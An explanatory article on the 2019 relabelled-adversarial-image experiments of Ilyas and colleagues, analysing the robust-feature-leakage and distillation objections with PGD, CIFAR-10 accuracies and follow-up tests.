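# Robust feature leakage and distillation as explanations of learning from relabelled adversarial images

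## The relabelled-dataset experiments and the two objections

Robust feature leakage and distillation are two proposed explanations of an experimental result in machine learning. In May 2019, six researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had taken a standard collection of small photographs, altered each one too slightly for a person to notice, and given it a new label that was usually wrong. A picture of a cat, for example, might be labelled "deer". They trained a new image classifier on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs. Surprisingly, it classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly in one version of the experiment and 43.7% in a harsher version, compared with 10% for blind guessing.

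Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, concluded that the alterations contain patterns that really distinguish classes, although people cannot see them. Other researchers reproduced the numbers but questioned the conclusion. One objection is that the alterations may also have carried faint traces of the patterns that people do see. Another is that the new classifier may have been indirectly copying the classifier that produced the alterations, which had learned from correct labels. The dispute is over how much each of these sources contributed to the accuracy.

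### Image classifiers and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. The classifiers in this dispute are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs labelled pictures through the network, computes a loss (a number that is high when the network gives the labelled class a low probability) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Using any pattern that predicts the label will lower the loss, whether the pattern is the outline of an ear or a texture that no person would think to look for.

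Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset that Alex Krizhevsky described in 2009. It has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They are divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A good network classifies about 95% of the test pictures correctly.

Accurate image classifiers can be fooled by adversarial perturbations, a weakness that Christian Szegedy and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2013. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, bounded in size and chosen to change a model's output. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network may now classify a cat as a deer with high confidence. An attacker can aim for any wrong class or for a particular one, called the target. Perturbations computed for one network also tend to fool other networks,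 a property known as transfer.

The standard method for finding a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For any picture $x$ and target class $t$, calculus gives the direction in which to change the pixels so that the network's loss for $t$ falls fastest. PGD moves the picture a short way in that direction, computes the direction afresh and moves again. If the picture has strayed further from the original than the size limit $\varepsilon$ allows, the algorithm pulls it back to the nearest permitted point, which is the "projection" in the name. In symbols, one step is

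$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x_k - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x_k,t)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k,t)\|_2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step length and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the pulling back. Distance here is ordinary Euclidean distance, the L2 norm: square the change in every pixel value, add the squares and take the root.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (three colour values for each pixel). In the MIT experiments, a perturbation could have a length of at most 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the picture, changes each number by about 0.009, or roughly two steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

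### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ from pictures to real numbers. How furry a picture looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of pixels that has no name. They state the definitions for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution $D$.

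A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho .$$

The feature tends to be positive on pictures of one class and negative on pictures of the other. It would equal the label on every picture if $\rho$ were 1, and would not help a linear classifier if $\rho$ were 0.

A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if

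$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma ,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations of $x$ and "inf" stands for the lowest value that any of them can reach. An adversary who knows the true label does the worst possible thing to each picture, within the limit, and the feature still points to the right class on average. This is a robust feature. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$. It predicts the label on ordinary pictures, and small perturbations can turn its prediction round.

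A feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, $f(x)=w\cdot x+c$, makes the difference concrete. The worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ runs along $w$, forwards or backwards depending on the label, and lowers $y\cdot f(x)$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|$ for every picture. Robust usefulness is therefore ordinary usefulness minus $\varepsilon\|w\|$. Because every feature has variance 1, $\|w\|$ equals $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of natural pictures along that direction. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, a feature with usefulness 0.4 keeps 0.3 under attack if pictures vary a lot along its direction ($\sigma=5$), but drops to $-0.6$ and points to the wrong class if they vary little ($\sigma=0.5$). Consistent but faint patterns are thus natural candidates for non-robust features, and it is not very surprising that people overlook them.

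The definitions have drawn criticism, some of it in the online journal *Distill*'s August 2019 discussion of the paper. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data and differs only on inputs that never occur naturally, so by this definition every dataset has non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, described "contaminated" features, which combine a robust pattern, such as a cat's outline, with a brittle quantity unrelated to cats. The sum predicts the label but a small perturbation can flip its prediction, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though all its predictive power comes from the outline. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal definition does not quite match the intuitive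 idea, so the case for non-robust features that matter in practice rests on the experiments.

### How the relabelled datasets are made

The construction begins with a teacher, a ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer network design) that has gone through normal training on the correctly labelled pictures. Ilyas and colleagues then do the following for each training picture $x$ with true class $y$:

1. Choose a target class $t$.
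2. Run 100 steps of PGD, each of length 0.1, to lower the teacher's loss for class $t$, never going further than 0.5 from the original picture. The result is approximately
$$x_{adv}=\underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L_C(x',t),$$
where $L_C$ is the loss under the teacher $C$.
3. Store the altered picture with the label $t$ and throw the true label away.

Five steps in a straight line would reach the limit, so PGD uses most of its 100 steps to search along the edge of the permitted region for the point that the teacher assigns most strongly to $t$. After PGD has processed the whole training set, a newly initialized network, the student, trains normally on the stored pairs. The student's clean test accuracy is its accuracy on the original test images with their true labels.

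Everything then depends on how the experimenter chooses $t$. In the random-target dataset, D_rand, the target is a uniform draw from all ten classes. The true class is in the draw too, so about one picture in ten keeps its correct label by luck. The design needs this. If the draw left out the true class, a visible cat would count as evidence against the label "cat", and visible patterns would carry information about the labels, if only of a misleading kind. With all ten classes in the draw, a picture of a cat is equally likely to get any label, and before the perturbation its contents have no statistical connection to the label it gets. The property that Ilyas and colleagues want the dataset to have is

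$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{D}_{rand}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\;\begin{cases}>0 & \text{if } f \text{ is non-robustly useful under } D,\\ \simeq 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $y$ now stands for the new label. Non-robust features should predict the new label, because PGD has flipped them to match the target. Robust features should be nearly irrelevant, since a perturbation of length 0.5 cannot do much to them.

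In the fixed-target dataset, D_det, a rule sets the target: it is always the class after the true one, $t=(y+1)\bmod 10$. Airplanes become automobiles, cats become deer, and trucks wrap round to airplanes. Every label is wrong, and wrong in the same way. The intended property is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{D}_{det}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\;\begin{cases}>0 & \text{if } f \text{ is non-robustly useful under } D,\\ <0 & \text{if } f \text{ is robustly useful under } D,\\ \in\mathbb{R} & \text{if } f \text{ is not useful under } D.\end{cases}$$

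The second line makes this the harsher test. Every image labelled "deer" in D_det is a picture of a cat, with a cat's ears and fur, plus a perturbation towards "deer". A student can fit these labels by learning to call cat-like things "deer", and nothing in the training data would contradict this rule. But the rule would hurt its accuracy on the clean test set, where cats are labelled "cat". The third line covers features that do not predict the class of natural pictures. They may have any correlation with the new labels, since they cannot help on clean pictures regardless of what the student learns from them.

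Both equations describe what the procedure aims for. Nobody can list all the features of a photograph and check the sign of each, so Ilyas and colleagues use trained networks in place of direct access to the features and describe the procedure as an approximation. They also acknowledge that on D_rand the perturbation can leave robust features "slightly correlated" with the target.

D_det also rules out Goh's contaminated features as a full explanation. PGD could flip only the brittle part of such a feature and would leave the cat's outline unchanged. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team's contribution to the *Distill* exchange, that the student would then associate outlines with the wrong class and fail on clean pictures.

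### The accuracies

Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger ImageNet photographs sorted into nine kinds of animal. For Restricted ImageNet, they limited the size of the adversarial change to 3 and again used 100 steps of length 0.1.

| Training set | Clean test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
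| D_rand | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| D_det | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the natural baseline for D_rand is the 10% accuracy of random guessing. The baseline for D_det should be lower, because a student that had learned only the robust patterns would call cats deer and deer dogs, and would score close to zero on the true labels. This makes the 43.7% accuracy on D_det in one respect more striking than the higher accuracy on D_rand.

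Some of the gap of about 20 points between the two datasets could come from different training settings rather than from the misleading robust features in D_det. After a search over settings, the team trained the D_rand student with a learning rate of 0.01 and data augmentation (random variations of the training pictures), and the D_det student with a learning rate of 0.1 and no augmentation.

The Restricted ImageNet column needs more care than it usually gets because its nine classes are very unequal. "Dog" covers 118 of the roughly 200 original ImageNet classes, so if the test set keeps ImageNet's equal number of pictures per original class, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Label frequency doesn't favour "dog" in either relabelled dataset, since D_rand spreads labels evenly and D_det labels dog pictures as the next class. Still, a modest lean towards "dog"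 from any cause would raise the score considerably, so 64.4% can't be interpreted as it would be on ten equal classes, and the CIFAR-10 figures are a better basis for argument.

Normally one sets aside part of the training data to decide when to stop training. In these experiments the set-aside part would be relabelled too, so it could not show how well the student does on real labels. To guard against having accidentally tuned the students to the CIFAR-10 test set, Ilyas and colleagues also tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of the same kind by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, whose pictures differ slightly in distribution from the originals. The D_det student scored 44%, no worse than on the original test set, and the D_rand student scored 55%, about eight points lower than on the original. Both scores are better than one would predict from how other published models' scores change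 between the two test sets, so overfitting to the test set is not a plausible source of the result.

A mistake in the code does not explain the effect either. Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each rebuilt the experiment independently and got the effect, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), the overview of the *Distill* exchange. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) later reported 62.0% on D_rand and 33.4% on D_det in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

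It is less clear how sensitive the result is to the limit $\varepsilon$ on perturbation size. A reviewer raised this question on the NeurIPS review page for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). It is a good question because a larger limit gives PGD more room to shift robust features along with non-robust ones, and the paper lists only one limit for each dataset.

### World 1 and World 2

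Before 2019, researchers mostly treated adversarial examples as a malfunction. Some blamed the high dimension of the input space, others overfitting to a finite training set, and others networks' nearly linear response to small changes. In the *Distill* discussion, the MIT team framed the question as a choice between two worlds, and Nakkiran adopted this framing as the team had explained it to him.

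In World 1, adversarial perturbations exploit directions that have nothing to do with the classes. A network behaves erratically on inputs that are unlike natural pictures, and PGD finds such inputs. The perturbation that makes one network classify a dog as a "cat" is a quirk of that network. In World 2, perturbations exploit directions that are useful for classification. The perturbation adds something that real pictures of cats have more of than real pictures of dogs, so we would expect it to fool other networks that have learned to tell cats from dogs.

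Engstrom and colleagues remark that World 1 would be good news, because better training with less overfitting might then remove the vulnerability. In World 2, a network is vulnerable because it has learned its task well using features that people would not choose, so removing the vulnerability requires steering it towards other features.

Engstrom and colleagues use a simplified version of World 1 to show how the relabelled datasets bear on the choice. Suppose the teacher puts a large weight on some quantity $f(x)$ that does not help classify natural pictures. An attacker can then push a picture into either class by making $f(x)$ slightly positive or slightly negative. A student trained on these pictures, relabelled to match, comes to rely on $f$ because it predicts the labels very well within this dataset. But $f$ is noise on clean pictures, so the student should do no better than chance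 on them. Actual students did far better, so the perturbations that PGD finds must contain something that helps classify clean pictures, which rules out a pure World 1.

Engstrom and colleagues claimed less than their paper's title may suggest. They list "adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the things they did not mean to say. Their thesis is that adversarial vulnerability can arise from features that are useful for correct classification, and that fixing bugs will therefore not be enough to remove it.

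Even this thesis requires a step that is missing from the cartoon. The accuracies show directly that the perturbations carry something useful. We can conclude that this is a set of non-robust features in the data only if the equations for D_rand and D_det hold well enough in practice, and if the student is learning about the data, in any sense that matters, rather than about the teacher. The two objections challenge these two conditions.

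### Robust feature leakage

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) proposed that the student trained on D_rand "picks up on faint robust cues in the attacks". PGD follows the teacher's gradient, and a normally trained teacher relies on robust features as well as non-robust ones. Each step therefore also moves the robust features a little towards the target. In Nakkiran's example, airplanes usually appear against blue sky, so an attack that pushes a dog towards "airplane" may well make the whole picture slightly bluer.

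A shift that small could hardly matter, one might think, when the picture is still obviously of a dog. An example from Engstrom and colleagues shows why it could. Let a single feature $f$ equal $+1$ on every cat and $-1$ on every dog, and let the attacker move it by at most 0.1. The feature is plainly robust. Give the pictures random labels, with $t=+1$ for "cat" and $t=-1$ for "dog", and the average of $t\cdot f(x)$ is zero. Now run the attack. Dogs with the target "cat" go from $-1$ to $-0.9$, cats with the target "cat" go from $1$ to $1.1$, and the other two groups shift the same way towards "dog". Averaged over the four equally common groups, $t\cdot f$ comes to

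$$\tfrac14\left(-0.9+1.1+1.1-0.9\right)=0.1 .$$

The correlation is weak but has the right sign, so a linear classifier that trains on enough such pictures will give $f$ a small positive weight. The test pictures are unmodified, so $f$ is back to its full strength of $+1$ or $-1$, and the classifier gets every one of them right. A small amount of robust signal in the training data can therefore produce high accuracy on clean test pictures, because the classifier only has to learn the sign of the feature's correlation with the label.

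Applied to D_rand, the objection is that some of the 63.3% accuracy comes from robust features, whose correlation with the new labels PGD has raised slightly above zero. If so, a classifier with access to robust features alone should beat chance after training on D_rand, and Goh reported one that reached 23.5%. On D_det, the attack also shifts robust features slightly toward the new labels, but leaves them strongly negatively correlated with those labels. Every cat is now labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", and the attack moves $f$ only from $\pm1$ to $\pm0.9$, so the average of $t\cdot f$ is $-0.9$.

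The point is still relevant to recent work such as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which applies the random-target construction to five collections of medical images. The reasoning is that a student that beats chance on the clean test set must be using only non-robust features. This holds only if the correlation between robust features and the new labels is zero or too small to matter.

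### Distillation

The other objection draws on knowledge distillation, a technique in which a student network learns to behave like a teacher network by training on its outputs. Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used it in 2006 to compress large models into small ones, and Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave it its familiar form and name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

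The student usually trains on the teacher's full set of probabilities, called "soft targets", instead of a single correct answer. Suppose the teacher gives a picture 90% for "dog", 8% for "cat" and almost nothing for "truck". The 8% indicates that this dog looks somewhat like a cat, which the label "dog" alone would not. Over thousands of pictures, the probabilities show which things resemble each other. According to *Knowledge distillation beyond model compression* (2022), the relative probabilities of the incorrect labels hold information about how the teacher generalises. Researchers call this information dark knowledge, and it means that a student can learn from the teacher's wrong answers and near misses.

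Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the students of D_rand and D_det are doing a version of this. Their labels look wrong to a person, but they are the teacher's own answers, since PGD altered each picture with the aim of making the teacher classify it as $t$. To train on such a dataset is to train on a long list of inputs together with what the teacher makes of them. Information about the teacher has "leaked" into the examples, in Wallace's word, and the student uses it to recover some of the teacher's features. (This leak has nothing to do with Goh's. Wallace means information about a model, whether it concerns robust features or not.)

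The objection is that the student does well on clean pictures because the teacher does, and the teacher does well because it trained on 50,000 correct labels. Adversarial perturbations are one way to get the teacher's behaviour into a dataset, but Wallace argues that they are not necessary. If so, a student should also be able to learn from a teacher's errors on unaltered pictures.

Unlike ordinary distillation, the relabelled datasets use no soft targets. Each image has a single label, chosen at random or by a fixed rule rather than by the teacher, so the label by itself contains no dark knowledge. Anything the student learns from the teacher must come through the perturbation, in the relation between the altered pixels and their label.

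The two objections can therefore both explain the same part of the student's accuracy, because Goh's is about the kind of pattern the student learns and Wallace's is about where the student got it. A student might learn from its teacher to associate blue skies with airplanes, which would be both distillation and robust feature leakage. Or it might learn a texture too faint for people to see, which would be distillation of exactly the features that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The shares of accuracy due to the two mechanisms need not add up to 63.3%.

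Ilyas and colleagues themselves described a companion experiment, in which they rebuilt the training images to match a network's internal activations, as a form of distillation. They distinguished it from methods that encode a network's particular weights in a dataset, because they aimed to control which features the dataset contains. Whether the distillation objection threatens their conclusion depends largely on whether the student reproduces one particular teacher or learns to use the same patterns in the data.

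## A linear test for robust signal in the relabelled data

Robust features can contribute to the 63.3% accuracy on D_rand only if PGD leaves them correlated with the new labels. To test whether it does, Goh wanted a classifier that used only robust features. Restricting a deep network in this way is hard because nobody can list the features it uses, so Goh chose ten features simple enough to prove robust and trained a new classifier on them alone.

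### Ten features with a proof of robustness

The ten features are the class scores of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. The classifier has one template $w_i$ per class, with a weight for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image. Its score for class $i$ is $f_i(x)=w_i\cdot x$, and it predicts the class with the highest score.

Ilyas and colleagues define robustness only for two classes, so Goh proposed two conditions for ten. First, a feature's average correlation with at least one class must not fall below zero when an adversary applies the worst perturbation of L2 length up to 0.25 to every picture. Second, on at least 80% of the test pictures, no such perturbation may change the answer of the classifier that supplies the features. The ten features satisfy both conditions.

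Linearity makes it possible to prove this with algebra. For a single feature, robust usefulness is simply usefulness minus $0.25\|w\|$. For the whole classifier, take a picture that it assigns to class $i$. A perturbation that makes class $j$ win must close the gap between the two scores, and the shortest one that does so has length

$$\frac{(w_i-w_j)\cdot x}{\|w_i-w_j\|}.$$

If this exceeds 0.25 for all nine other classes, no perturbation within the limit can change the predicted class. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers usually test them by attacking them with PGD. A network that withstands PGD could still fail against a better attack.

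The features have to be simple enough to allow a proof, which makes them crude. Each template adds up pixels at fixed positions, so it can detect a blue upper half but not an ear whose position varies between images. Fine detail is also of little use to it. In a separate comment on linear features, Goh found that high-frequency patterns were less useful and less robust than broad, smooth ones for telling trucks from frogs.

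After training on D_rand, the classifier with access to these ten features got 23.5% of the clean test images right. After training on D_det, it got 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.

### Why a faint correlation is enough

The cat and dog example of Engstrom and colleagues shows how both results can come about. Their feature, $+1$ on cats and $-1$ on dogs, has a correlation of $+0.1$ with the random new label $t$ after the attack. Suppose we fit a linear rule with no threshold, which answers "cat" whenever $w\cdot f(x)$ is positive. In half of the training pictures the new label happens to match the animal and $t\cdot f=1.1$. In the other half, $t\cdot f=-0.9$. The usual logistic loss is then

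$$\tfrac12\log\left(1+e^{-1.1w}\right)+\tfrac12\log\left(1+e^{0.9w}\right),$$

which is lowest at about $w=0.2$. With this weight, a clean picture of a cat gets a 55% probability of being a cat, and so does a clean dog of being a dog. The rule fits only half of its training labels and is barely more confident than a coin toss, yet it sorts every clean picture correctly.

With swapped labels, as in D_det, the correlation of $-0.9$ makes the fitted weight negative, and the rule gets every clean picture wrong.

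Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much signal has leaked. An attack that moved the feature by 0.05 or by 0.2 would also have produced 100% accuracy, so we can't infer from Goh's 23.5% how far PGD shifted the robust features.

Chance correlations can also be mistaken for leakage. With random labels and no attack, the correlation would be zero only on average. In any finite dataset it would be slightly positive or slightly negative, and the rule would score 100% or 0% accordingly. For 50,000 pictures, chance correlations are typically about $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or 0.0045, so a correlation of 0.1 would stand out clearly and one of 0.005 would not. Accuracy should vary much less with ten features and ten classes than in the example, but Goh reports no control run on unperturbed pictures with random labels, which would have shown how far the score can move from 10% by chance. A score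 of 23.5% is probably too high to be due to chance, especially since the leakage argument predicts a score above 10%.

The 6.81% on D_det, which Goh describes as negative leakage, is about what we would expect if leakage made no noticeable difference there. A classifier that has learned the shifted labels answers with the class after the one that the picture resembles. It therefore gets a clean picture right only by mistaking it for the preceding class, for example by taking a truck for a ship and so answering "truck". If the linear classifier recognises the pictured class with accuracy $a$ and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine other classes, this happens in a fraction $(1-a)/9$ of cases. Setting that equal to 6.81% gives $a\approx39\%$, close to the 40% or so that linear classifiers usually reach on CIFAR-10 pixels. This is only a rough check, because real mistakes are not evenly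 spread.

### 23.5% out of what?

Goh gives the D_rand result as 23.5% "(out of 88%)" and the D_det result as 6.81% "(out of 44%)". The figures in brackets are evidently the accuracies of deep students. The 44% agrees with the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues report for D_det on CIFAR-10, but their CIFAR-10 accuracy for D_rand is 63.3%. The same table gives 87.9% for D_rand on Restricted ImageNet, but Goh's features and test images come from CIFAR-10.

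Goh most likely took one figure from the CIFAR-10 column and the other from the ImageNet column by mistake. The paper has another CIFAR-10 figure near 88, the 87.68% scored by a student trained on the companion dataset that the team rebuilt to match an ordinary network's internal activations. That figure would be just as wrong here because it comes from a different dataset.

Goh might also have been quoting a replication, since Engstrom and colleagues credit Goh with rebuilding both datasets in their overview of the *Distill* exchange. In that case, 88% would be the right comparison. It would be odd, though, for a replication to beat the original by 25 points on D_rand and match it almost exactly on D_det. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% when they repeated the D_rand experiment. Neither Goh's comment nor the overview lists a correction, and the MIT team's reply does not mention the figure.

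The choice matters for anyone who wants to turn the result into a share of the accuracy:

| Way of counting | Out of 88% | Out of 63.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole accuracy | 27% | 37% |
| Share of the accuracy above 10% chance | 17% | 25% |

With the corrected denominator, leakage looks more important than Goh's wording implies. Measuring accuracy above chance seems fairer, because a classifier that had learned nothing would still score 10%. The ratio is then 13.5 points out of 53.3, or about a quarter.

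### What the number is a lower bound on

Goh concludes that robust features can explain at least 23.5 points of the accuracy on D_rand, and calls this a weak lower bound. This is a reasonable lower bound on what some classifier can extract from robust features in D_rand, but it does not follow that robust features contributed at least 23.5 points to the 63.3%.

The deep student may have made little use of the robust signal that the linear classifier used. PGD pushed the non-robust features hard towards the target, so they predict the new labels much better than robust features do. A network that already fits the labels with non-robust features gains little from also using the robust ones.

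The accuracies of separate classifiers are also not additive. Suppose that non-robust features alone would have given the student 63.3% accuracy, and that the student gets right every picture the linear classifier gets right. Removing the leaked signal would then not lower the student's accuracy, although the ratio in the table would still be 37%. The ratio could also understate the leaked signal's contribution, because a weak cue that settles many close calls can contribute more in combination with other features than it does alone. Removing the leaked signal from D_rand and retraining the student would measure its contribution directly.

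Ten linear templates probably miss much of the robust signal that a deep network could find. Goh suggests that nonlinear features, such as those from a robust deep network, could raise the bound. To judge by how much, we would want to know the accuracy of the same ten features when the classifier trains on clean images with correct labels, but the experiment does not include this baseline.

A linear classifier on linear features is still a linear classifier on pixels, so its accuracy can reach only about 40%. D_rand thus recovered 13.5 of at most 30 or so points above chance, or nearly half. An adversarially trained network reaches about 91% on clean CIFAR-10 images, according to Ilyas and colleagues. If its features leaked in the same proportion, a nonlinear version of the test would score around 46%. We have no strong reason to expect the same proportion, and a deep student scored only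 25.2% on random-target data from a robust teacher, but the calculation shows how much the expected score depends on the baseline.

The 23.5% also may not all come from robust signal. Goh certified the features against perturbations of length 0.25, but the perturbations in D_rand can be as long as 0.5. A feature with usefulness 0.3 and $\|w\|=1$ has a robust usefulness of 0.05 at a radius of 0.25 and $-0.2$ at 0.5. It would pass Goh's condition for a single feature but count as non-robust under the limit used to make D_rand, so its contribution would support Ilyas and colleagues.

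The proof covers the individual features and the original robust classifier, but not the new classifier trained on those features. The new classifier can subtract one score from a nearly identical one. Such a difference varies little across natural pictures, so a small perturbation may reverse it. Training on D_rand could even favour these fragile combinations, since a given shift is larger relative to their natural spread.

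The D_det result is somewhat reassuring, because if PGD had reversed the ten features wholesale, a classifier trained on D_det would have learned the correct association and scored above 10%. But fragile combinations could still play a role on D_rand. On D_det they compete with robust features that predict the shifted labels at nearly full strength, and on D_rand that competition is much weaker.

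### The authors' reply

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues call the concern valid and the experiment a clever demonstration that leakage can happen. They say the concern was one of their main reasons for building D_det. They still draw two fairly modest conclusions from D_rand, that PGD's perturbations change features of the data and that networks can learn from training sets that look mislabelled to people. They base their main thesis, that non-robust features are sufficient for generalization, on D_det.

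This is a good defence, since leakage cannot make the robust features in D_det helpful. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that the D_det student's predictions matched the true test labels 43.7% of the time, but matched labels shifted to the next class only 16.2% of the time. If the student had mostly relied on the robust features, its predictions would have matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones.

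Goh agrees, and describes the D_det result in the comment as on stronger footing. Goh finds it plausible that non-robust features drive most of the accuracy there, and identifies this as the original paper's thesis. The disagreement is therefore confined to D_rand, where Engstrom and colleagues say in their *Distill* overview that leakage contributes "a little bit".

D_det also gives a rough upper limit on leakage's contribution to D_rand accuracy, which the linear test cannot give. Robust features hurt the student on D_det, where it reaches 43.7%, so its accuracy should be at least that high if they neither helped nor hurt. On D_rand, where the student reaches 63.3%, robust features help if they have any effect. Leakage therefore adds at most 19.6 points, which is 31% of the D_rand accuracy, or 37% of the part above chance. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the limit is 28.6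 points.

This argument assumes that the two datasets contain equally useful non-robust signal and that the students trained equally well on them. The second assumption is uncertain because the training settings differed. If both hold, the limit is probably higher than necessary, because some of the gap must come from robust features lowering accuracy on D_det.

### A later test with nonlinear features

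Nobody appears to have published a version of Goh's test that uses the features of a robust deep network instead of the linear templates. The closest experiment is in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), which trained a student on the relabelled data without restricting what it could learn, then tested it on images meant to contain only robust signal. This comes closer than Goh's test to measuring which signals the student uses.

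To make such a test picture, Springer and colleagues start with an ordinary test picture and a second picture chosen at random. They alter the second by gradient descent until it produces activations similar to the first's in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network, then give it the first picture's label. Nothing in the random picture predicts that label, so only the robust network's features should link the altered picture to it. They repeat this with robust networks trained against perturbations of four sizes, from 1/16 to 1, and use ResNet-50 students on CIFAR-10.

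| Training data of the student | Clean test accuracy | Accuracy on robust-only pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 94.1% | 56.3–79.9% |
| Random targets, as in D_rand | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% |
| Fixed targets, as in D_det | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% |

The random-target student's 21% to 23% happens to be very close to Goh's 23.5%. Leakage could explain the student's result, but Springer and colleagues argue mainly that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of the patterns people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose, and that a picture containing the robust pattern also contains these pieces. A student that had learned only non-robust features would then still do better than chance on these pictures.

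They use the fixed-target student as a control because leakage cannot explain a positive score there. Its accuracy stayed slightly above 10% at every strength, and they take that figure as a lower bound on what this entanglement can account for.

The random-target student did 8 to 12 points better than the control. Some of the difference may come from leakage, but some must come from the misleading robust features in the control's training data, and the experiment cannot separate the two. With a smaller network and a reduced-resolution version of the nine ImageNet animal classes, the difference was only about 1 to 8 points. Both students trained on relabelled data also did worse on clean images than those of Ilyas and colleagues, so the exact figures may not apply to the 63.3% result.

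The test pictures may not be purely robust either. Crawford and colleagues used the same kind of construction to build a training set from a robust network's features, and trained an ordinary network on it. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, that network's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Most of the successful attacks at that size seemed to work through non-robust features, which suggests that the supposedly robust pictures still contained them. If the pictures that Springer and colleagues used for testing also contained them, some of the 21% to 23% comes from recognising ordinary non-robust features, and leakage accounts for less of it.

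## Relabelled data made with a robust model

Another way to test how much a student can learn from leaked robust signal is to use a teacher that relies mostly on robust features. In the appendices to their paper, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt D_rand and D_det with such a teacher and trained ordinary students on the new datasets.

### How a robust teacher changes the perturbation

The robust teacher is a ResNet-50, like the standard one, but it has gone through adversarial training. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each picture as it stands. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst picture within the permitted distance:

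$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y)\right].$$

Before each weight update, PGD alters the training pictures in seven steps of length $\varepsilon/5$, each in the direction that raises the network's loss for the true class. The network then trains on the altered pictures with their correct labels. Relying on an easily reversed feature would give it a high loss on these pictures, so training steers it towards features that are harder to reverse. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the trained network correctly classified 90.8% of clean test pictures, and 70.9% when an attacker could alter them up to that limit. The standard network scored 95.3% and 0%.

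When PGD uses the robust network as a teacher, it follows the gradient of a function that depends mainly on robust features, so it mainly changes those features. For example, natural pictures might vary with a standard deviation of 5 along a robust feature $r$ and 0.5 along a non-robust feature $n$, with the two features' pixel directions at right angles. If a teacher gives both features equal weight, its gradient is ten times as steep along $n$'s direction as along $r$'s. A perturbation of length 0.5 then shifts $n$ by about one standard deviation and $r$ by only 0.01 standard deviations. If a teacher uses only $r$, the whole perturbation goes into $r$ and shifts it by 0.1 standard deviations. In this example, the robust teacher therefore leaks ten times as much robust signal and adds no non-robust signal.

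### Which signal the students followed

Ilyas and colleagues tested the D_det students on clean pictures, both with the true labels and with each true label replaced by the next class, as in the training data.

| Teacher | D_rand student, true labels | D_det student, true labels | D_det student, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Robust | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

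When the teacher was robust, the student trained on D_det learned the rule that a person would see in the data, and called cats "deer". Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to robust features, which is slightly more specific than the results support. A robust teacher's perturbation probably also leaves many of the cat's original non-robust features in place, and in this dataset those features predict "deer" just as robust features such as the ears do. The 65.5% therefore shows that the perturbation reversed little of what marks the picture as a cat, but not which kind of feature the student used.

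With a standard teacher, the student trained on the same cats labelled "deer" but learned mostly from the perturbation. It also learned something from the visible cats. The true and shifted classes together make up 59.9% of its predictions, which leaves 40.1% for the other eight classes, or about 5% each. The student predicted the shifted class three times as often as the average for those eight.

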